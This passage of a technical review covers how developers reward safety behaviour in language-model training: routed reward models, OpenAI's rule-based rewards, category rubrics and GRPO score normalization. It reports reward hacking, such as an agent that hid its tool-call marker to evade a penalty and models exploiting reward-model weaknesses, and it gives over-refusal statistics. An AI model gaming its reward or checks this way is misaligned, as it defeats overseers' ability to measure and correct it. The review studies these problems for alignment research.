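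This is good evidence that the coding judge mattered. It also suggests that the choice of reward model didn't protect coding, which is unsurprising because coding and chat shared a reward model. For safety, the most helpful experiments would test routed reward models without judges, and judges with a single reward model, but both are missing.

The false refusal results have a further problem. As part of its general chat task, Meta trained on XSTest, a published test for models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. It also drew on XSTest when writing its own false refusal test. PPO saw the same training prompts, so exposure alone can't explain CRPG's lead. But in the CGPO runs, a judge failed every refusal of those prompts, which is close to training directly for the test. I would expect a false refusal rate above 0.04 on unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts.

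### A third category for agents

A chatbot's worst answer is a piece of text. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, may also delete files or send money, and the right response to a risky but legitimate request is often to check first. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, built a router at the Chinese company Ant Group with a separate reward for such requests:

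| Label | Example | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reserve a science-fiction book for a library user | Use a tool without asking first |
| Sensitive | Delete the temporary files in a system folder | Ask for confirmation, then act only if the user agrees |
| Malicious | Collect all the cloud credentials and email them | Refuse and use no tool |

The researchers had a DeepSeek model write 20,000 user prompts to specification, filtered them, and checked the remaining ones by hand. During training, the agent works in a simulated environment, where a program answers its requests for confirmation with a random yes or no. On a sensitive prompt, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it asks for confirmation and then obeys the reply, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always asks earns nothing on benign prompts, so neither always asking nor never asking earns rewards in both categories.

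At first, the reward for malicious prompts only penalized tool calls, which the program detected by looking for the marker that opens one. The model learned to leave out the marker and still tried to use the tools. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize refusals and changed the reward to also require a clear refusal.

They tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training:

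| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own malicious prompts | 0.9 | 99.2 | 5.6 | 97.3 |
| Own sensitive prompts | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Public agent safety benchmark | 15.3 | 69.9 | 31.9 | 88.8 |
| Own utility test | 56.0 | 97.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| Berkeley tool-use benchmark | 95.3 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| Berkeley benchmark, live version | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 32.2 |

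The near-perfect scores are on prompts that came from the same generator as the training data. Gains on the public safety benchmark are smaller but still large. In the last two rows, the larger model lost 27 points on one version of the Berkeley benchmark and more than half its score on the other, which is hard to reconcile with Sha and colleagues' claim that general performance didn't fall significantly.

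The reward for benign prompts may be part of the reason. It checks that the agent made a tool call in the right format, with a name and arguments, and didn't ask for confirmation, but not that it chose the right tool or gave sensible arguments. Even a perfect router would have sent every benign prompt to this reward, which barely measures usefulness.

Tool output can also contain attacks, such as hidden commands in a web page. The researchers trained a second version of each model to also warn the user about malicious output and wait for confirmation. On their own test of such attacks, the 14B model scored 94.6, compared with 10.9 for the version trained only on user prompts. But its score on the public benchmark of risky user requests fell from 88.8 to 43.5, so adding a category for one threat seems to have undone much of the progress on another. The researchers don't explain the drop or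 compare separate rewards with a single reward for all prompts.

### What have other developers disclosed?

Not all recent training recipes switch rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection AI, describes something close to a router. The company labels its safety prompts harmful or harmless and sets up its judge differently for each type of task. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over harm categories and conversation turns. These figures reflect all of the model's training, so they are weak evidence about the judge.

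Academic groups have gone further in shaping each reward. Kim and colleagues multiply the score from whichever source applies by the result of a format check. For harmful prompts, Zhou and colleagues give a higher reward the earlier the model identifies the danger in its reasoning.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, takes the opposite approach and uses a single open reward model, with a length penalty, to score every answer in its human-preference training stage. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers also tried a more varied set, but the reward model had trouble scoring it reliably, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. They kept prompts with complex instructions out of this stage for a similar reason. Meta sends such prompts to a judge that can check them,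 whereas the *Rufus-Air* developers chose prompts that suited their reward model. This is much simpler, but it limits the stage to teaching what one reward model can score.

A pipeline also needs no router if all its prompts belong to one category. For an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for safety on only the two harmful groups of WildJailbreak. The team had the model write eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since those offer nothing to compare. Such one-sided training risks over-refusal, so the team sensibly measured the refusal rate separately and included 210 benign prompts in the test.

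NVIDIA uses the categories earlier, when it makes the reward model's training data. According to the *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report, the preferred answer in each pair is safe, but the rejected answer depends on the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the rejected answer is unsafe. NVIDIA gets these answers either by using a known attack or by asking directly and keeping the answers that a moderation classifier flags. For a safe prompt, the rejected answer is an unnecessary refusal, which NVIDIA produces with a template. Five models write the answers, for variety.

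A reward model trained on these pairs can give the same refusal a high score on one prompt and a low score on another. The developer can then use prompts without category labels during reinforcement learning, but the reward model has to infer the category from the text. If it mistakes the question about killing a Python process for a harmful request, there is no label to correct the error, and the trained model learns to refuse.

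For the later *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA wrote a policy on how to respond to unsafe prompts. Depending on the case, the model should point to support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the benign part of the request and ignore the rest. NVIDIA wrote example answers of these types for the model to learn from, so the category determines the example and the reward doesn't have to switch.

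Relying on a learned reward model may get harder as the models being trained improve. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit the reward model's weaknesses, especially when the reward model is smaller than the model being trained. NVIDIA built Ultra's reward model from an earlier stage of Ultra and had it reason before scoring. This reduced the problem, but NVIDIA still found many failures.

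## How do category-specific rules work when added to a shared reward model?

A developer can reward different behaviour on different prompts without swapping reward models. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI uses the same helpfulness reward model on every prompt and adds a second score on the safety-relevant ones. The prompt's response type (hard refusal, soft refusal or comply) determines which rules produce that second score. OpenAI kept using such rewards after GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

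OpenAI trained the helpfulness reward model only on comparisons of how helpful answers were, and none of them involved requests for unsafe content. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, its scores didn't distinguish between perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and forbidden content, so the added rules rank them.

### From yes-or-no statements to a score

The rules are built on propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. OpenAI's list has 21, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply", "judges the user" and "complies with at least part of the request". OpenAI split its policy this way because language models judge narrow questions more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

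A language model, the grader, then estimates how likely each proposition is to be true. It gets the prompt, the answer, a description of the proposition and a few examples, and replies "yes" or "no". The training program uses the probabilities of the two words instead of the reply, so a doubtful case can get 0.6. OpenAI chose a grader fine-tuned only for helpfulness because it was more precise at labelling forbidden content. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

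Next, rules turn combinations of propositions into ranks. OpenAI gives a simplified version:

| Rank | Hard refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses, doesn't judge the user, doesn't comply | Complies and is helpful |
| Less good | Refuses but judges the user | Complies but isn't helpful |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Doesn't comply |

The full version has five ranks, including separate ones for nonsensical answers and forbidden content. The program calculates each rank's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

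The same proposition can count for or against an answer. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one. Detailed rules can also correct habits that come from human raters. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. The soft-refusal rules rank answers higher when they list no specific resources.

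The last step is a sum:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is the probability of a proposition or a rank, and each w is a weight. There are 20 terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for prompts the model should answer. OpenAI fits the weights so that the total ranks a set of synthetic answers in the right order.

### The same refusal on two prompts

One of OpenAI's example prompts asks how to create a bomb, and another asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Suppose the model answers both with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Because the answer is the same, the grader gives the same probabilities for both prompts. In this example, the invented probabilities are 0.98 that the answer refuses, 0.05 that it judges the user, 0.02 that it complies and 0.02 that it is helpful.

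Under the hard-refusal rules, the probability of "ideal" is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.91. The probability of "less good" is 0.05 and that of "unacceptable" is 0.02. Rescaling raises "ideal" to 0.93. Under the comply rules, "ideal" is close to 0, "less good" is 0.02 and "unacceptable" is 0.98.

For the weights, we can borrow a set that OpenAI chose by hand for a side experiment: 1 for an ideal answer, ⅓ for one with minor faults of style, −⅓ for an unacceptable one and −1 for forbidden content. The refusal then gets 0.93 + 0.05/3 − 0.02 ≈ 0.93 on the bomb prompt and 0.02/3 − 0.98/3 ≈ −0.32 on the baseball prompt. The table adds invented scores from the reward model, which here prefers bomb instructions to a refusal:

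| Prompt | Answer | Reward model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Short refusal | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.43 |
| Bomb | Refusal that scolds the user | 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Bomb | Instructions | 1.2 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Baseball | Short refusal | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| Baseball | Useful advice | 1.5 | 0.91 | 2.41 |

The total ranks all five answers correctly, but only because the reward model's mistake is small. The rules score the short refusal 1.93 higher than the instructions. If the reward model had scored the instructions higher than the refusal by more than that, training would have favoured the instructions.

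### How well did it work?

OpenAI compared three large models. The first learned only from helpfulness data. For the second, annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added these ratings to the data for a single reward model. The third used the rules. Members of the research team then judged the answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

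| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe than the human-data model, but it needlessly refused far fewer requests. For example, the human-data model refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. All three models performed about the same on four standard benchmarks of general ability.

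OpenAI combines the two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness data alone and 91.7 for human safety data. The model with no safety data scores higher than the one with human safety data, which is a reason not to rely on F1. The safety column also overstates every model's safety, because OpenAI calculates it as a share of all answers and 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless.

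A tougher test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. According to Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier, 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-based model and 98.8% for the human-data model. A developer who cared mainly about avoiding forbidden content could reasonably choose the human data.

The rules can also correct an overcautious reward model without retraining it. OpenAI added them to the reward model trained on human safety data and used the sum to train a smaller model. The smaller model's over-refusal rate fell by about 16 percentage points, but it produced forbidden content slightly more often.

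### Which parts made the difference?

OpenAI fine-tuned the rule-based model on synthetic examples of ideal answers before reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples, it also fine-tuned a medium-sized model on the examples and then continued with the helpfulness reward model alone. This model was safer than one trained without the examples, but less safe than one trained with the rules. It also lost the ideal refusal style, which the helpfulness reward model gave no credit for. After fine-tuning, 56% of its answers to hard-refusal prompts had that style, but after reinforcement learning none did. With the rules, the figure rose to 77%.

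Another run used only the rules on safety prompts and kept the reward model for other prompts. This is plain routing, so it allows a fairly direct comparison between replacing the shared reward and adding to it. The rules-only model avoided unsafe responses in 94.1% of cases and over-refusals in 91.3%, compared with 94.5% and 93.7% for the full method. It refused slightly more, but the standard errors are over one point each, so the difference could be noise. The test also counts only refusals and forbidden content, so it wouldn't show whether answers to acceptable prompts became duller or less accurate without the reward model.

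The size of the grader mattered more. OpenAI tried four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4 and the next trained with about 0.5% as much computing. The last three columns show how often the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one:

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
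| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The extra-small grader did worse than chance on the propositions, yet the total reward still ranked most hard refusals correctly. Its errors were concentrated on prompts that the model should answer. This fits the training results, in which safety stayed about the same across grader sizes but over-refusal fell as the grader grew. A developer who uses a very small grader would probably get a model that is safe but refuses too much, and a safety test alone wouldn't detect the over-refusal.

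Refusal style varied less regularly with grader size. It was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. OpenAI's explanation is that the weakest graders mostly encourage refusing, so the model gets good at refusing, while somewhat better graders train it to refuse less often but can't yet recognize good style.

### Why did the first human-data model refuse everything?

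The human-data model in the comparison was OpenAI's second attempt. The first had a "perfect" safety score because it refused every acceptable prompt in the test set.

The cause was a shortage of bad refusals in the preference data. OpenAI had told annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt, but had not specified how often the answers to an acceptable prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the acceptable prompts had a low-ranked refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on about three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and it learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to make the trained model worse.

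To fix this, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals and, for every acceptable prompt, replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with one of them. NVIDIA's data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* avoids this gap because the rejected answer to a safe prompt is always a refusal.

With rules, OpenAI doesn't need a reward model's data to include such examples. If the model refuses an acceptable prompt during training, the comply rules lower that answer's reward directly. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a researcher can edit a grader's instructions and recheck them against the 518 labelled answers. A gap in human data may go unnoticed until a training run has finished.

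### What are the costs of adding instead of replacing?

The main benefit of a shared reward model is that the rules can stay simple. They only have to catch faults that are easy to recognize, such as refusing a harmless request, while the reward model can score the quality of the answer. OpenAI describes setting the strength of the rules so that they enforce the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than necessary. The reward model therefore still strongly influences things like writing style.

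Adding rules to a shared reward model leaves the model's bad preferences in the sum. The rules have to outweigh them, so weights that suit one reward model may be wrong for another. A high score from one source can also make up for a low score from the other, as in the bomb example. Replacing the reward model with rules on safety prompts removes this conflict, but then only the rules measure quality, and they do it badly. OpenAI says that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

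Alibaba's Qwen team used score caps to limit the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In an experiment for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a helpfulness reward model scored every answer, but an unsafe answer could get at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. With visible reasoning turned off, the model refused 96.6% of test prompts when trained with the safety classifier as its only reward, and 5.3% when trained with the caps. One independent safety check passed 98.1% of answers from the model trained with caps, but a stricter one passed 86.5%.

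Those caps don't depend on the prompt's category, so they penalize refusals even when someone asks for bomb-making instructions. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, and the model must have answered most of them without refusing, presumably by redirecting the user or giving only safe information. Some developers may want this, but it wouldn't suit a policy like OpenAI's, which calls for briefly refusing requests for help with crime.

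*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) tested a shared reward model for chatbots whose answers pass through a safety filter. Ball and Haupt added a term to the reward that grows as the filter becomes more certain that an answer is safe or unsafe, because borderline answers are the hardest to filter. When they removed the reward model and kept only this term, the smallest of their four models began refusing nearly everything, while the larger three did about as well as before. A shared reward model may therefore matter most as a safeguard for small models.

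Another experiment made the safety term depend on the prompt's category and left out the reward model. Helpfulness fell for all four models and harmfulness rose for three. However, this rule rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more blatantly unsafe, in the hope that the filter would catch them. The result is evidence against that rule but has little bearing on rules that reward refusing.

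### Newer rubrics that depend on the category

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained models with rubrics, meaning lists of criteria that a judge or program checks one by one. Much of this work drops the learned reward model but still needs category-specific rules.

*AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises its own rubrics during training. One medical rubric gave points for safety language and for recommending a consultation, so a model could earn them by refusing harmless questions. One fix penalized all refusals, which reduced generic refusals but also made the model too direct about medicine doses in high-risk cases. A later fix penalized a refusal only if the request was clearly benign and the answer offered no next steps or reason.

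A similar conflict appears when every prompt uses the same weights. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and built a reward from a weighted sum of 89 of them. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. They used the reward to select answers for fine-tuning, but the same conflict would arise in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rules avoid it by rewarding compliance only on prompts labelled as acceptable.

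Some recent methods use the same scorers for every prompt category but weight them differently. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a sum similar to OpenAI's. A safe answer earns 1.5 on a harmful prompt but only 0.5 on a sensitive one, where complying earns another 1.0. A refusal can therefore earn the full reward on a harmful prompt but only a third of it on a sensitive one.

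*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model to score each answer for safety, utility and honesty. Safety has priority on harmful prompts. With a plain sum, a high safety score could make up for a useless answer to a benign prompt. The formula for benign prompts uses a minimum to prevent this, at least for over-refusal.

Others change the judge's instructions. In both *RAPO* (2026) and *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a language model checks whether the answer refuses a harmful prompt or helps with a benign one. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) has a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, based partly on the prompt's safety label, but uses these rubrics only for testing.

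Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, use such individual rubrics to train agents. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each task, and programs check nearly all of them, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. The criteria fall into four groups, whose weights depend on the type of prompt:

| Prompt type | Helpfulness | Tool use | Tool inputs | Response safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
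| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The researchers compared the rubrics with a slightly adapted version of the all-or-nothing rewards that Sha and colleagues had designed for agents. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7 to 15.9 with the rubrics and to 24.2 with the simpler rewards. Scores on a tool-use benchmark were similar, at 79.5 and 80.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the difference in risk was smaller, with scores of 24.8 for the rubrics and 26.4 for the simpler rewards. A third model could no longer use tools properly after training with the simpler rewards, while the rubrics left its tool use intact and reduced its risk score from 37.1 to 28.2.

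Both methods in this comparison depend on the prompt's category, so the comparison supports using more detailed rewards within each category, but it doesn't show whether using categories helps. Loye and colleagues also had a judge choose the weights for each prompt, which worked about as well as the fixed weights in the table.

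## How are scores from different reward sources made comparable?

In a routed pipeline, different reward sources score responses to different prompts, but all the scores are used to update the same model. If helpfulness scores typically differ by several points and safety scores by a tenth of a point, the updates may depend almost entirely on the helpfulness scores. Developers therefore rescale the scores, and the way they do it affects what the model learns.

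The mismatch comes from how developers train the sources. Scores from a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons have no fixed range and are meaningful only relative to each other. A safety classifier outputs a probability, and once the language model being trained mostly behaves well, most of these probabilities are close to 1. DeepSeek used both kinds of source in the same stage of R1's training. Xu and colleagues at Meta point out that a pairwise reward model's range can also vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so part of the problem exists even with one source.

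### Two groups of answers

Suppose the model writes four answers to a harmless prompt, which go to a helpfulness reward model, and four to a harmful prompt, which go to a safety classifier. The scores are invented:

| Source | Scores | Minus the average of all eight | Standardized within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −2, 0, 3, 7 | −3.49, −1.49, 1.51, 5.51 | −1.18, −0.59, 0.29, 1.47 |
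| Safety | 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | −0.59, −0.49, −0.49, −0.49 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

With a common baseline, the helpfulness numbers are about six times as large in total as the safety numbers. The safety numbers are also all negative, so training would push the model away from three perfectly safe answers only because helpfulness scores are higher. PPO's critic can learn a different baseline for each prompt, which would fix the negative numbers but not the difference in spread.

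GRPO standardizes the scores in each group separately, and the standard deviation is 3.39 for helpfulness and 0.043 for safety. After standardization, the gap between the best and worst answers is 2.65 for helpfulness and 2.31 for safety. Neither source dominates, but a difference of 0.1 in safety now counts almost as much as a difference of 9 points in helpfulness. Any pipeline that uses GRPO, including R1's, does this rescaling automatically.

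### Side effects of dividing by the spread

Standardization removes information about how far apart a group's scores were. The safety advantages would still be −1.73 and 0.58 whether the worst response scored 0 for giving a full bomb recipe or 0.999, which is probably not meaningfully different from the other scores.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why enlarging tiny differences does harm by treating each score as true quality plus noise:

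rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

When scores are noisy, their standard deviation includes both the real differences between answers and the noise. If the answers are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up to the size a real difference would have. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical bound in which, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its scores.

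Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts with a single reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The division made little difference on maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

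A developer can limit the noise by making the safety score coarser. Kim and colleagues take the highest harm score that a moderation service gives an answer in any category, s, and set the safety reward as follows:

r = 1 if s is below 0.1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The threshold is meant to leave the model more freedom to explore. It also makes all clearly safe answers tie, so GRPO can't rank them on meaningless differences. But an answer with a harm score just above the threshold gets a reward of about 0.9, and if the rest of the group is safe, this produces the lopsided safety group in the table.

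Pass-or-fail scores limit the effect further. With eight answers per group, the standard deviation of a group with both passes and failures is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives this bound and shows that it fails for fractional scores. The paper trains models to recommend items that people have named. If 40 people gave suggestions, an item named by only one of them could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. In one run with such scores, a 3-billion-parameter model drifted uncontrollably from its starting point after about 850 steps. This was a worst case, since a different model trained normally with a control on answer length.

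### When every answer gets the same score

If all four answers to the harmful prompt are refusals that score 1, the standard deviation is 0. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the prompt, so its refusals don't improve, though safety isn't harmed.

These silent groups can affect training more than the scaling does. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often prompts with right-or-wrong scores contributed to an update. Easy prompts contributed on an average of 5.26 steps per run, and prompts labelled unlearnable on 2.14. When prompts labelled unlearnable did contribute, their scaling factor was about 17% larger, so the scaling can't explain why the model learned less from them.

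In a routed pipeline, the harmful prompts are likely to be the first to stop contributing to updates. As the model gets safer, every response scores 1 in more of their groups, while a helpfulness model's continuous scores almost never tie exactly. A batch that is half harmful prompts could therefore produce updates based almost entirely on helpfulness. If the model then became less safe, unsafe answers would reappear in some groups, and those groups would contribute to updates again.

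When every answer in a group refuses a harmless prompt, the reward model will probably still give the refusals slightly different scores. GRPO will enlarge those differences and teach the model to prefer the higher-scoring refusals. It can't teach the model to comply, because no answer in the group complies. A baseline computed across many prompts can at least make all the refusals less likely, if their scores are comparable with those on other prompts.

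### Squashing and calibrating

The simplest way to give unbounded scores a fixed range is to pass them through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

r′ = σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

Kim and colleagues apply a sigmoid to their helpfulness scores so that both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The helpfulness scores in the example become 0.12, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.999. But the sigmoid compresses differences near the ends of the range, so the four-point gap between the two best answers shrinks to 0.05. The result also depends on where the reward model puts zero. If it scored every answer to this prompt 5 points higher, all four would fall between 0.95 and 1.

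Kim and colleagues then use GRPO, which standardizes scores within each group, so the sigmoid affects only the spacing of scores within a group, not the balance between their two sources. The sigmoid also makes every score positive, so multiplying by 0, their penalty for an answer in the wrong format, always lowers the score. Without the sigmoid, this penalty would raise a raw score of −2 to 0.

Meta's calibrated reward avoids the arbitrary zero by comparing each answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt:

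R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ))

Here ȳ is the baseline answer, which can be the example answer from the fine-tuning data, the preferred answer from the reward model's training data, or an answer the starting model wrote before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the probability that the new answer beats the baseline. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes scores comparable across prompts and stops one huge raw score from dominating an update. Their CRPG method doesn't divide by each group's spread, so the update keeps the calibrated scale.

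Comparability depends on the baselines being about equally good. In the example, the best answer scores 7, so its calibrated reward is 0.98 against a baseline that scores 3 but 0.12 against one that scores 9. A developer who uses expert answers as the baseline for one category and the starting model's answers for another would be holding the two categories to different standards.

The formula also requires a reward model trained on pairs, and Meta has one for safety as well as one for helpfulness. If a developer applied the formula to a classifier's probabilities, the difference inside the sigmoid could only range from −1 to 1, so every reward would lie between 0.27 and 0.73. With a perfectly safe baseline, which would score 1, the safety scores of 0.9 and 1 would become 0.475 and 0.5.

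Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested almost the same formula, averaged over several baseline answers. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared it with the model they had started from, using a language model as judge:

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
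| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from baseline answers | 70.8% |

The model trained on raw scores kept earning more reward while its answers became useless, and running standardization didn't prevent this reward hacking. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid worked better with a baseline, but the benefit was smaller under GRPO, probably because much of it came from making PPO's critic more stable. The experiments used one reward model at a time, so they support using the calibrated reward to train on pairwise scores but don't test whether it balances two sources.

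Another option is to keep only the order of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which ranks the answers in a group and maps the ranks to fixed values, for example −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. This suits reward models trained on pairs of answers, because the size of the gap between two scores may mean little. But a small gap then counts as much as a large one, so a safety classifier's many near-ties would again be turned into full-sized differences.

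### Whitening, centring and weighting

For its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta chose between a safety score and a helpfulness score for each answer, then whitened the combined scores. Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch of scores and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

r′ = (r − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Meta used the logit function, the inverse of the sigmoid, to turn the probabilities back into unbounded scores. It then whitened these scores to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

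Whitening sets the overall size of the rewards, but it shifts and scales the scores from both sources by the same amounts. If the eight scores in the example are whitened together, the gap of 9 becomes 3.67 and the gap of 0.1 becomes 0.04, which is still a ratio of 90 to 1. Llama 2's two reward models were both trained on preference pairs, so their scores were probably less mismatched than these. Whitening each source separately would correct the average mismatch between sources, but not the differences between prompts.

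Centring subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by anything:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group's scores

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division gives extra weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. That may be an advantage in safety training, where one unsafe answer in a group of sixteen is a rare failure that the developer wants to correct.

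Later results on centring are mixed. Li and colleagues found gains, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.06 on its measure of how honestly a model expresses uncertainty. But *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracy gains of only 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths, about as large as the random variation between runs. These results fit the explanation that division mostly hurts when scores are continuous and noisy.

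In a routed pipeline, centring brings back the original mismatch, because nothing corrects for the difference in range. It works better if the scores already share a range. The table shows the gap between the best and worst answer after each treatment, for the original safety group and for one in which the worst answer scores 0:

| Treatment | Helpfulness | Safety, worst answer 0.9 | Safety, worst answer 0 |
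|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Whitening all eight together | 3.6–3.7 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Group standardization | 2.65 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Sigmoid on helpfulness, then centring | 0.88 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last row looks the most sensible because a serious safety failure counts about as much as the difference between a poor answer and an excellent one, and a slight lapse counts for much less. CRPG is similar but uses a calibrated reward instead of the plain sigmoid.

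A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and weight each category's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. This has the same effect as the task weights ρ₁ to ρ₅ in Meta's pipeline. But one fixed weight can't correct a mismatch that changes from group to group. In the example, safety would need a weight of about 78 to match the spread of the two groups, but only about 8 if the worst safety answer scored 0. Weights make more sense after the scores have a common scale, when they can be used to set how much each category matters.

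### Methods for several rewards on one answer

Much recent research on GRPO with multiple rewards deals with a different case, in which several sources score the same answer and the program adds up their scores. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (*MO-GRPO*, 2025) prove that the reward with the larger standard deviation then dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the final advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

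Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

Aᵢ = (r₁ᵢ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + (r₂ᵢ − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂) + …

Both correlations in the example become 0.71. The researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually some of its answers contained no Japanese. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 35.6% of the time. This rose to 42.6% with centring alone and 68.8% with MO-GRPO.

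At NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same sum and then standardize it across the whole batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
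| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division here meant that the model never learned the format, which is a warning against treating centring as a safe default.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the plain sum of the centred rewards but change the denominator:

Aᵢ = (sum of the centred rewards) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards)

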